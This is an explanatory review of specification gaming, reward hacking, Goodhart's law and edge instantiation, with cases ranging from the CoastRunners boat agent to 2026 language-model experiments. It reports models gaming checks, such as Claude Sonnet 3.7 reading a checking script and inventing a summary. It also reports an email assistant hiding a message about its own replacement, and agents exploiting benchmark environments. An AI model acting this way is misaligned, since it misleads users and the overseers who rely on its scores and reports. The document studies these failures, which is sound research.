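# Edge Cases in Objective Specification and Methods for Anticipating Them

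## Objectives, proxies and the gap between them

Objective specification is the task of telling an AI system what to achieve in a form that a computer can score. The score usually matches what the objective's author wants in ordinary cases but fails to in some unusual ones, and a system that searches hard for a high score can find one of these. The standard example is a boat-racing agent that OpenAI trained in 2016.

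Most people understand the goal of the video game CoastRunners as finishing a boat race quickly and ahead of the other boats. However, the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the researchers assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing, and they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games. They then trained an agent on it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards the actions that brought more of it. The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear some time after a boat hits them, and it circled there, timing its turns to hit each target as it reappeared. Although it kept catching fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track,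 it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than a boat can by completing the course normally.

The objective rewarded points, but the researchers wanted a fast finish. Someone who plays CoastRunners as a race collects points on the way to the finish, because the targets lie along the route. In the lagoon, however, a boat can collect points indefinitely without getting any nearer to the finish. The researchers' assumption that points would reflect progress in the race held for the ways of playing they had in mind.

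Accounts of the case differ on what the points were. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes them as a shaping reward, which designers add along the way to make a task easier to learn. OpenAI's own account describes them as the game's score. On that account, the researchers used a measure that the game's makers had built for human players, and nobody designed a bad reward for the agent.

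### Where each part sits in training

The *objective* is the formal score that a system is selected, trained or instructed to maximise. The *intended goal* is what the person who set the objective wanted, including unwritten requirements such as keeping the boat from burning. A *proxy* is an objective used in place of an intended goal that nobody can fully state or measure. Rudner and Toner (2021) argue in *Key Concepts in AI Safety* that the usual design of machine-learning algorithms forces designers to rely on proxies. The designer of an image classifier wants correct labels on any image, but can only write down "make the fewest mistakes on this set of labelled images". That proxy happens to work well, and Rudner and Toner point out that many of the field's greatest advances came on tasks where a good-enough proxy was fairly easy to find.

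Training is a loop. The *policy*, the rule or model that chooses actions or answers, produces an output, such as a run of the game, a computer program or a summary. Something scores that output. An update then adjusts the policy's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely.

In CoastRunners, the game did the scoring. For computer code, the scorer is often a *verifier*, a program such as a test suite that checks whether an output earns reward. For a task like summarising, where it is hard to write a program to identify good answers, developers can train a *reward model* on human preferences and use it to score outputs. Rudner and Toner describe an early experiment with this method, in which people watched pairs of videos of a simulated robot and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. The robot learned to do a backflip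 from hundreds of these judgements.

The intended goal influences the policy only through the score. Rudner and Toner distinguish the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (the proxy the designer puts in) and the revealed specification (what the system actually does). A difference between the ideal and design specifications can go unnoticed until the system's behaviour reveals it.

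An *edge case* is a possible solution on which the objective and the intended goal disagree, usually one far from the examples the author had in mind. If J(x) is the score of a solution x and G(x) is how well x meets the intended goal, the troublesome edge cases have high J(x) and low G(x). An output of this kind is an *exploit*. J(x) can also be low when G(x) is high, as when a faulty test rejects a correct program, but a search for high scores moves away from such solutions.

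Krakovna and colleagues describe a robotics task in which the designers wanted a red Lego block on top of a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent earned the reward by flipping the red block over. Once someone has seen the flipped block, it is obvious that, to rule this out, the objective also needed to require that the red block's top face be above its bottom face and that its bottom face line up with the top of the blue block.

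Verifiers and reward models have the same kind of edge cases. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave language models a set of tasks in text files, one of which was empty, and told them that a loose check would look for a correctly formatted answer to every task. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed that the article it had to summarise was missing, read the checking script, and made up a summary. Learned rewards can fail because human judges are fooled. Krakovna and colleagues describe a grasping task in which the agent held its hand between the camera and the object, so the people rating the videos thought it had grasped the object.

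### Bugs, ambiguity and misgeneralised goals

A programming bug makes code depart from its specification. The problem in CoastRunners was different. The game counted target hits as designed, so fixing every bug in it would still have left the lagoon exploit in place. Ordinary debugging compares code with its specification, so it cannot catch errors in the specification itself.

A bug can also create an edge case. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagine an agent that gets extremely high reward by exploiting a buffer overflow, a memory error, in its reward function. They write that, from the agent's point of view, this is simply how the environment works, and the strategy is as valid as any other. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They attribute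 the problem to the designer's assumption that the simulator's physics were sound, which the designer may not have been aware of making. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 first-hand accounts, distinguishes gaming the training signal from breaking the environment's intended constraints, but notes that its categories overlap somewhat. That seems right, since one event can be both a fault in the code and an edge case of the objective.

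Ambiguity is a different problem. "Tidy the desk" might mean straightening the papers or filing them. A helper sometimes picks the wrong reading, but a short question settles which one was meant. A formal score has only one reading, but the search keeps whatever scores best under it, so the errors are all biased in the same direction. Dharna and colleagues imagine a household robot whose designer wants everything put where it belongs, but whose objective is to minimise visible clutter. Hiding things under tables does very well on that objective, even though the phrase "visible clutter" is clear.

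When language models take their instructions in prose, it is harder to tell whether unwanted behaviour is just an error of judgment, and one experiment by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues uses a control to do so. A model acting as an email assistant decides which messages its user should read. One message suggests replacing the user's email assistant with a better one. In the control version, the message suggests replacing the user's assistant for Slack, a workplace chat service. A model that had merely misjudged which emails matter would hide both messages about equally often. The experimenters therefore count only how much more often the model hides the message about its own replacement.

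In goal misgeneralisation the reward is correct and the policy learns the wrong thing from it. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports the best-known case, from a game called CoinRun in which the agent must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin lay at the end of the level. When the experimenters moved it elsewhere, the agent ran competently to the end and missed it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know beforehand, in the company of an expert bot that visited them correctly. The agent learned to follow the bot. Paired at test time with a bot that took the spheres in a wrong order, it followed that one too and ran up negative reward all the way, although it could observe the reward. (Shah and colleagues reserve the term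 for competent failures. When they turned the agent's view upside down it merely got stuck, which they class as a failure of capability.)

We can distinguish the two problems by how the bad behaviour scores. Circling in the lagoon scored higher than human play, whereas following the wrong bot scored lower than standing still. The remedies also differ. In CoinRun, the failure became less likely as the experimenters randomised the coin's position in more of the training levels. More varied race courses would probably not have helped the boat much, as long as points remained the objective and some course had a lagoon. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that one system can have both problems, when its designers specify the goal imperfectly and what it learns also generalises badly.

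### Specification gaming and reward hacking

Researchers use two terms, inconsistently, for scoring well on an edge case. Krakovna and colleagues define *specification gaming* as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Anthropic uses the term in much the same way, for a model that satisfies the letter of its training but not necessarily the spirit. Amodei and colleagues had earlier used *reward hacking* for cases where an objective allows a clever, easy solution that perverts the designer's intent. They distinguished this from "negative side effects", where the objective leaves out something that matters, such as a vase in a robot's path.

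Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues observe that some writers confine "reward hacking" to reinforcement-learning training, while others apply it to any exploitation of an evaluation function, even after training. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) treats "specification gaming" and "reward hacking" as synonyms, but also lists specification gaming as one of six categories of reward hacking, alongside reward tampering, direct interference with the mechanism that produces the reward. It also reports a formal definition from Skalse and colleagues, under which a proxy is "unhackable" relative to a true reward if raising the expected proxy total can never lower the expected true total. The CoastRunners score is hackable by this definition because a boat that switches from racing to circling gains points but no longer finishes the race.

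*Specification gaming* here means scoring highly on an objective in a way its author did not intend. *Reward hacking* is specification gaming in which the score is a training reward.

The definition depends on intention, so a surprising solution is not necessarily an exploit. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo astonished experts with a pivotal move, Move 37, in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. Krakovna and colleagues place the flipped block and Move 37 on one spectrum and acknowledge that they have no objective way to tell the desirable solutions from the undesirable ones. Somebody has to compare the solution with what the objective's author wanted, because the objective itself doesn't contain that information.

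### From King Midas to 2016

The idea is much older than machine learning. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) used such stories to make an argument about engineering. He observed that the magic in them grants wishes literally. In "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as consolation money for the death of his son. Similarly, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity could bankrupt its owner by making unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it.

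Wiener also had learning machines in mind. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, checkers programs could already beat the people who had programmed them. Wiener reasoned that a machine built to direct a nuclear war would have to learn from war games, because it could not learn from real nuclear wars. If the game's rules for victory differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win "on points" at the cost of national survival. He argued that if people cannot step in once a machine has started, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

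Amodei and colleagues turned the warning into a research programme six months before OpenAI published the boat race. They defined a wrong objective as one whose maximisation does harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data", so better training cannot fix it. One cause they identified is that an agent often sees its goal only in part, so a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes. Another is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. An office-cleaning robot's success may ordinarily go with the amount of bleach it uses, but a robot rewarded for using bleach can pour it down the drain. Amodei and colleagues argued that such cases turn up in too many fields to be put down to careless designers and more likely share general causes, though in 2016 this was an inference from scattered examples.

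### Incomplete contracts

Economists and lawyers had reached a similar view of contracts between people. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares these contracts to reward functions. A person who delegates work would ideally sign a complete contingent contract, which fixes the reward for every action in every state of the world. Such contracts are routinely impossible to write because people cannot foresee every circumstance, drafting takes effort, and a court cannot verify some of the facts that matter. A promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it does not cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are likewise "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

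When one part of a job is easy to measure and another is hard, rewarding the measurable part more strongly can make overall performance worse. Economists have used this result to argue for paying teachers a fixed salary, since pay tied to test scores shifts effort from creative problem-solving to test preparation. The equivalent for a self-driving car may be a deliberately weak reward for speed, because courtesy to other drivers is hard to score.

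Contracts and reward functions differ in what fills their gaps. Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box she carries across a room and doesn't mention the vase in her path. She walks around it, because law and custom supply an implied term, and she could lose money, her job or her reputation if she broke it. A robot with the same payment rule has only the express term. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will have to draw on norms from outside the reward. They do not think designers can write those norms in beforehand, because whether the vase matters depends on the case. For example, the boxes may hold urgently needed medical equipment, or the vase may be sacred.

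*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, for which a complete contract would need a correct reward for every pair of input and output, more than anyone could specify. Unlike the box-moving robot, language models train on a vast amount of human writing and so have met most of the implied terms, but they still game their specifications. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that every frontier model they tested did so at least some of the time in a majority of their eight settings, and that an explicit instruction not to exploit the flaw reduced the behaviour without ending it.

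## Why the highest-scoring solution is often an extreme one

An objective that is nearly right can still produce solutions that are far from what people want. The CoastRunners agent, for example, stopped racing. Two general mechanisms push high-scoring solutions towards extremes like this. A search for high scores tends to sacrifice things people want that the objective leaves out, and it tends to pick out solutions whose scores contain the largest errors.

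### Variables that the objective leaves out

The first mechanism, described by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, is that a system optimising a function of n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them, will often set the others to extreme values. People may care a great deal about one of those others. The extremes arise because variables often compete for the same time, money or space, even though the objective doesn't favour extreme values as such. The system can keep gaining a little more of what the objective counts by giving up a little more of what it doesn't count, until there is nothing left to give up.

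*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this competition. A state of the world, s, is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute that people care about. People's utility U(s) rises with each number. A constraint C(s) ≤ 0 represents limited resources, and C also rises with each number, so once the resources run out, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute k cannot fall below a minimum b_k. The designers can describe only J of the L attributes to a robot, and they give it a proxy that rises with each of those J. The robot gradually changes the world within the constraint, eventually bringing the proxy as close as it can to its highest attainable value.

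In their first theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles at a particular state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its floor there. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the process could not have settled. They point out that this outcome is not necessarily bad, since the floor may be tolerable.

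Their second theorem gives a condition under which the outcome must be bad. For every utility level u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u must be compact, which loosely means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or undesirable. If this holds, then for any proxy of this kind, any omitted attribute and any level u, however low, there is a floor for that attribute low enough that completing the optimisation leaves people with utility of u or less. So the loss has no limit if even one omitted attribute can fall far enough. Conversely, if the condition fails, there is some proxy that a robot can maximise while utility keeps returning to a fixed level.

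The condition fails, for example, when there are two attributes, utility is A + B, and A + B cannot exceed 10. A robot that maximises A can keep lowering B forever, but people gain as much A as they lose B, so utility stays at 10. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns rule this out, provided that utility and resource use are each a sum of separate terms for each attribute and that every unit of an attribute uses at least some fixed amount of resources. The utility from spending more resources on an attribute has to shrink towards zero as the attribute grows. The robot then eventually exchanges things people value for things worth almost nothing to them.

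Their own example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue (A), engagement quality (B), content diversity (C) and community well-being (D). Utility is A + B + C + D. The squares of the four numbers can sum to at most 100, which represents users' finite attention and limited screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers use A + B as the proxy. The system ranks content at random or by date at first, so diversity and well-being start high. Suppose it starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), which uses the whole budget of 100, and A and B then rise equally while C and D fall equally.

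| State (A, B, C, D) | Proxy (A + B) | Utility (A + B + C + D) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Near the start, a small gain in A reduces C by only a seventh of that gain, so utility rises with the proxy until utility peaks at 20. By (7, 7, 1, 1), a small gain in A reduces C by seven times that gain. The final step raises the proxy by 1 percent and eliminates the remaining diversity and well-being. Someone watching only the proxy would not notice the peak in utility, because the proxy rises throughout.

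These figures assume that no attribute can go below zero, so utility ends only a little below its starting value. With floors at zero, a proxy that includes more attributes also leads to a better final state. Optimising one attribute ends at a utility of 10, three at 17.3, and all four at 20. The unbounded loss in the second theorem requires much lower floors and a constraint under which lowering an attribute further keeps freeing resources. A sum-of-squares constraint stops freeing resources below zero, since −3 uses as much of the budget as 3 does.

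*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) reports a related proof by Wang and Huang that an agent optimising an evaluation with finitely many dimensions must under-invest in the dimensions of quality that the evaluation omits.

How far Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result applies to real systems depends largely on whether the things people care about really compete for the same resources, and on how far the optimisation goes. They show that if a robot could hold every omitted attribute at its starting value, then, with a suitably chosen proxy, any gain in the proxy would be a gain in utility. Doing this is hard when nobody can list the omitted attributes. It can also leave the robot with nothing to do: in the example, C and D already take up 98 of the 100 units, so a robot that had to preserve them could not improve on the starting point. (They also analyse designers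 who revise the proxy as the world changes.)

### Selection of errors

Now suppose the objective leaves nothing out but measures quality with some error. A developer generates 100 candidate answers and keeps the one with the highest score (*best-of-K* selection with K = 100). Each answer's score is its true quality plus an error. Quality and error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the score has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51, so the winning answer's score averages 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.55. Because quality and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, on average half of that 3.55 is quality and half is error.

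Picking the highest-scoring answer still improves quality here, even though the winner's quality is only half its score. A random answer has an average quality of 0, the winner averages about 1.77, and the winner under a perfect scorer would average 2.51. Trying 10,000 candidates instead of 100 raises the winner's average quality to about 2.7.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, derive a more general formula for normal distributions. If quality has variance a, error has variance b and their covariance is c, the average quality of solutions that score above a high threshold m approaches m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c), which is m/2 in the best-of-100 example. They call the effect benign when average quality keeps rising with the threshold, even though the correlation between score and quality falls towards zero among the highest scorers. By this formula, more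 optimisation lowers quality only if a + c is negative. The score would then be negatively correlated with quality among ordinary solutions too, so a modest sample would reveal the problem.

Very large errors are very rare under a normal distribution, but errors need not be normal. They may instead follow a *heavy-tailed* distribution, in which the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. Financial returns are a well-known example. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, it is usually because one of them is enormous, not because both are fairly large.

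Suppose a scorer is exact except that one answer in a thousand triggers a flaw, which adds a bonus to its score, and these bonuses vary enormously in size. With ten candidates, the chance that any of them triggers a flaw is only about 1 percent, so the winner is almost always the best answer, with an average quality of about 1.5. With 10,000 candidates, about ten trigger flaws, and the one with the largest bonus wins. If the bonus is unrelated to quality, the winner is on average no better than an answer picked at random.

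Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They study how the average quality of all solutions scoring above a threshold changes as the threshold rises. If error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average returns to what it was without selection. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, the average rises without limit.

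*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) estimates how selective one can safely be when errors have thick tails. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting anything narrower than roughly the top half can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about the top 14 percent, and safely selecting the top 1 percent requires a correlation of 0.99995. In the best-of-100 example, where errors were normal, further selection still helped at a correlation of only 0.71. A developer can therefore infer little from a high correlation about how hard it is safe to optimise without also knowing something about the tail.

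Training amplifies errors in a similar way. Developers who train a language model on a learned reward usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model. In theory, the best policy under this penalty multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(r/λ), where r is the reward and λ is the strength of the penalty. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits the reward into αq + (1 − α)s, where q is true acceptability, s is a spurious feature that the preference data happened to reward, and α is the weight on acceptability. The exponential applies to both parts, so training favours answers with a high s as well as acceptable ones. An appendix gives a case in which the reward looks predictive during training, yet training on it lowers the share of acceptable answers.

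The penalty is meant to stop a policy from reaching outputs where the reward is badly wrong. It usually measures how far the policy is from the original model by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities the two give to each output. Kwa and colleagues show that the penalty can fail when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose a policy copies the original model except that, once in a million outputs, it produces something with a score of a million. Its average score rises by about 1. If the high-scoring outputs become rarer and their scores more extreme, the KL divergence shrinks towards zero while the gain in score remains. People get no real improvement, because almost every output is the same as before. With light-tailed errors, the original model is so unlikely to produce scores this high that a policy producing them even rarely gets a large penalty.

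Kwa and colleagues also examined the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) and 16,000 sequences from a chat model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, although the result for the larger model on random tokens was ambiguous. They then ran an automated search for high-scoring sequences. A policy that used the best sequence found 1 percent of the time would incur a large KL penalty, about 13 units, and gain less than 0.03 in reward. This is reassuring, but the test covered only two fairly small models, and no search can examine all of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences.

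More optimisation should keep helping when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that true performance eventually fell. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors are not independent of quality. In their example, quality is standard normal, and the scorer is exact for answers with quality below −1 or above 1. For the mediocre answers in between, it adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. Score and quality have a correlation of about 0.5 in a random sample, so the scorer looks useful. But an extremely high score almost always comes from a large error, and only mediocre answers have errors. As the search covers more answers, the highest-scoring one therefore becomes almost certain to be mediocre, even though none of the errors are heavy-tailed.

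When the error depends on the goal, optimisation can also be harmful rather than useless. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case where the worst solutions tend to have the largest errors, and the expected value of the goal falls towards its minimum as the score rises. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's worst case, the harm has no limit, even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, so checking only the average and spread of the errors would not reveal the problem.

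*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that developers cannot find out in advance which of these cases they face, because the error is a difference from a true goal that they cannot write down. This seems slightly too strong. People can often judge an output without being able to state the goal, so developers can at least have people check a sample of high-scoring outputs. However, stronger optimisation will reach outputs that were too rare to appear in the sample.

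### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimising a proxy can break its relationship with the goal.

In *regressional* Goodhart, selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for the difference between the measure and the goal. The best-of-100 example is their simplest model of it, in which the measure is the goal plus normal noise. They regard the effect as unavoidable, since any inexact measure has it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests it is the easiest variant to deal with, because someone who knows the distributions can correct for it with Bayes' rule, which in the example means halving the score. With heavy-tailed errors, the same correction would show that the winner is probably ordinary, but it would not find a better one.

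*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation leads to states where the observed relationship no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds faster than it was designed to measure. Problems caused by omitted variables are mostly of this kind. In the recommender, utility rises with the proxy up to (5, 5, 5, 5), then falls as the proxy rises further. The CoastRunners lagoon is another case. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between these two variants to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and considers the extremal kind harder to anticipate because it involves a sharp change in behaviour. Collecting more ordinary examples helps to measure noise, but may reveal nothing about a lagoon that players don't normally visit.

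*When Is Goodhart Catastrophic*, which presents an earlier version of the heavy-tail result, also classifies that result as regressional Goodhart and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's as extremal Goodhart. Real systems can have both mechanisms at once. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how high reward corresponds to quality early in a language model's training, but superficial features come to dominate the score as outputs move away from the data the reward is based on. The model learns to look good under evaluation, and the result rarely looks like a complete collapse.

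In *causal* Goodhart, someone acts on the measure, or on something connected with it, in a way that doesn't advance the goal. For example, a teacher who alters students' grades raises the measure without teaching the students anything. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives an example for language models. If informative answers tend to be both long and good, a reward model may learn to reward length, and optimising against it then produces longer answers that are no better.

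*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. The traditional story is that British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* judged the models in its experiments too weak to actively manipulate a proxy and warned that its findings might not hold for models that could. Claude Sonnet 3.7's made-up summary came closer to active manipulation.

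*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* questions these categories, arguing that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that ordinary selection noise does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection has some merit, because normal and heavy-tailed cases both count as regressional, even though more optimisation helps in the normal case and eventually achieves nothing in the heavy-tailed one.

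### Edge instantiation

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed a broader hypothesis about advanced AI systems, which he calls *edge instantiation*. For most objectives that people might write down or teach, he expects the highest-scoring solution to lie at an edge of the space of solutions and to seem weirdly extreme to people.

Bill Hibbard suggested that AIs could have the goal of making people smile, which they might learn from pictures of smiling people. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful system with this goal would fill the reachable universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. The score depends on the number of smiling faces, regardless of their size. Since more faces fit if each one is smaller, the system scores highest by making the smallest objects that still count as smiles. A maximiser would therefore choose these extreme objects, even though one picked at random from everything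 that counts might well be an ordinary face.

Another example comes from the story of the sorcerer's apprentice. Someone tells an artificial agent to fill a cauldron, expecting it to add about four buckets of water and stop. If the agent's score rises with the amount of water, 4,000 buckets score higher than four, so the agent floods the workshop.

Making the objective "good enough" instead of "as much as possible" can still leave an incentive for extreme measures, because the agent can raise its expected score by making success more certain. Suppose the agent scores 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise, so extra water earns nothing. Success is still uncertain, because a bucket may leak or someone may empty the cauldron. If adding four buckets succeeds with probability 0.999, the expected score is also 0.999. The agent might raise both to 0.9999 by building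 copies of itself that keep refilling the cauldron. The gain is tiny, but nothing in the objective counts against the extra measures.

A penalty of 0.001 for the extra measures would change the agent's choice in this example. But the designers would then have to define what counts as an extra measure, and that definition could have edge cases of its own.

The designers could also build an agent that accepts any plan with an expected score of at least 0.999 and stops looking once it finds one. This agent has no preference for flooding the workshop, but flooding is still an acceptable plan. Which plan it chooses depends on how it generates plans. Yudkowsky points out that an extreme plan may come up first if any part of that process optimises something else, such as its own use of disk space. Kwa and colleagues note that the threshold in their result could represent an agent that picks at random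 among acceptable actions. Most of those actions may be ordinary if the threshold is modest, but when the threshold is very high and the errors are heavy-tailed, the actions that pass are on average no better than unselected ones.

The recommender example suggests a limit to the hypothesis. When the objective includes all four attributes, the best state is (5, 5, 5, 5), the most balanced one available. Maximisation produced an extreme only when the objective left out an attribute. Yudkowsky similarly accepts that if human values were simple enough to write down in full, the highest-scoring solution would be what people wanted. His argument therefore relies on the difficulty of specifying values completely, as well as on two premises about the system.

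One premise is that the search is strong. A search that stops early may never reach the edge, and in the recommender example, stopping halfway would give the best result. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent maximising an expected proxy reward causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical number of bits of information about the true reward. It also proves that, for any amount of information, some proxy improves on present performance if the agent's capabilities are sufficiently limited. How strong the search must be to reach an edge case depends on how far away that case is. The methods of 2016 were enough to find the lagoon in CoastRunners, whereas making molecular smiley faces would take technology that nobody has.

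The other premise is that the system chooses by the score, not by what people meant by it. One objection is that a system clever enough to find the extreme solution would also be clever enough to see that nobody wanted it. A current language model can explain that someone who asks for a full cauldron does not want a flood. People also give such models instructions in ordinary language rather than as formulas such as a count of faces, and the models interpret those instructions using what they have learned from human writing.

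Yudkowsky answers that a system can understand an intention without acting on it. A maximiser may predict exactly how people will react to the flood and choose it anyway, unless its designers have made their intentions part of what it pursues. The objection is therefore convincing only if training produces systems that act on the intentions they understand. Training may do this to a considerable extent, since human raters tend to reject absurdly literal answers. But a score based on raters' judgements is still a proxy, and it can reward an answer that merely persuades them.

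The objection also doesn't apply to selection from outside the system. Even if a model sincerely tries to give the best answer every time, a developer who samples it 10,000 times and keeps the highest-scoring answer is relying entirely on the scorer, including its errors. A training update works in much the same way, since it reinforces answers that scored well regardless of why the model produced them. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* interprets the earlier literature similarly and treats the gap as a property of the proxy, not of the optimiser's intent.

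The most useful evidence comes from cases where a model knows what its user wants but something else scores higher. An experimenter can confirm that the model knows by asking it what the user wants, then observe what it does. If specification gaming came mainly from misunderstanding, it should become rare as models get better at answering that question, and a clear instruction should end it. If it came mainly from training on scores, it should persist in models that answer correctly and become more common with further training on a flawed score. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that an explicit instruction reduced gaming without ending it, which counts against misunderstanding as the whole explanation. This finding is weaker evidence for edge instantiation itself, because a made-up summary is a much less extreme solution than a flooded workshop.

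## Catalogues of edge-case failures, and how often current systems produce them

Several research groups have catalogued real examples of edge cases. The catalogues describe each case in enough detail to work out where the objective went wrong, but they are a poor guide to how common such cases are. Experiments from 2026 measure frequency more directly by giving language models tasks with a known flaw and counting the runs that exploit it.

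### The main catalogues

Many of the oldest examples come from digital evolution, a search method modelled on breeding. A program scores candidates, such as robot designs or pieces of code, using a formula called a fitness function, which is the objective. The program then copies the highest scorers with small random changes and repeats this over many generations. Researchers in the field had long told each other stories about fitness functions going wrong.

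*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) is a written collection of these stories. The organisers wrote to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes as what they call "greatest hits". The people behind each chosen submission became co-authors, so the accounts are first-hand. Some describe surprisingly good solutions or resemblances to biology, but many involve a badly chosen fitness function or a bug that the search exploited.

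Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, has kept a public list of specification gaming since April 2018. She started with 30 examples from existing lists and invited people to submit more through an online form. By 2020, she and her colleagues had counted around 60. A public copy, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 entries, the oldest from the early 1980s and the newest from 2021, though the original may have grown since it was copied. At least 15 of the 62 also appear in Lehman and colleagues' collection, so the two catalogues are not independent. Only one entry involves a language model, which learned to write fluent obscene text after a programming error reversed the sign of its reward.

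Newer collections cover AI agents, which are language models that can run commands and use other tools. Terminal Wrench (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) contains 331 exploitable task environments and 3,632 records of exploits in them. Researchers have also audited the benchmarks used to compare agents. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) cites one such audit as showing that exploits alone can sometimes earn nearly perfect scores on major benchmarks.

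### Where the gap lay

In most of the recorded cases, the objective left out a requirement, the search could change a measurement without changing the thing being measured, a simulator was inaccurate, or a judge could be fooled.

GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software by evolving changes to the code, is a simple example of how a missing requirement can cause failure. Its fitness function is the number of tests that the changed program passes. When MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order, but not whether they were the same numbers as in the input. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order. Lehman and colleagues attribute such failures to tests written with human programmers in mind. A human programmer would be unlikely to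 fix a sorting program by making it discard its input.

Experts also omit requirements that they find too obvious to mention. Gagné and colleagues used digital evolution to design a system of lenses, and the result was twice as good as two families of designs that earlier work had identified as probably optimal. It satisfied the formal specification, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. In another project, Marc Schoenauer tried to infer the layout of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions, using a standard criterion from geology as the fitness function. The search produced layouts with very high scores, but an expert said that nobody with even the smallest experience of seismic data could consider them a solution, because they were chaotic piles of many-sided rocks. Lehman and colleagues suggest that experts find such solutions so ridiculous that they don't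 think to exclude them in advance. If so, experts who are asked to list every requirement will leave out some that they would recognise immediately on seeing a bad output.

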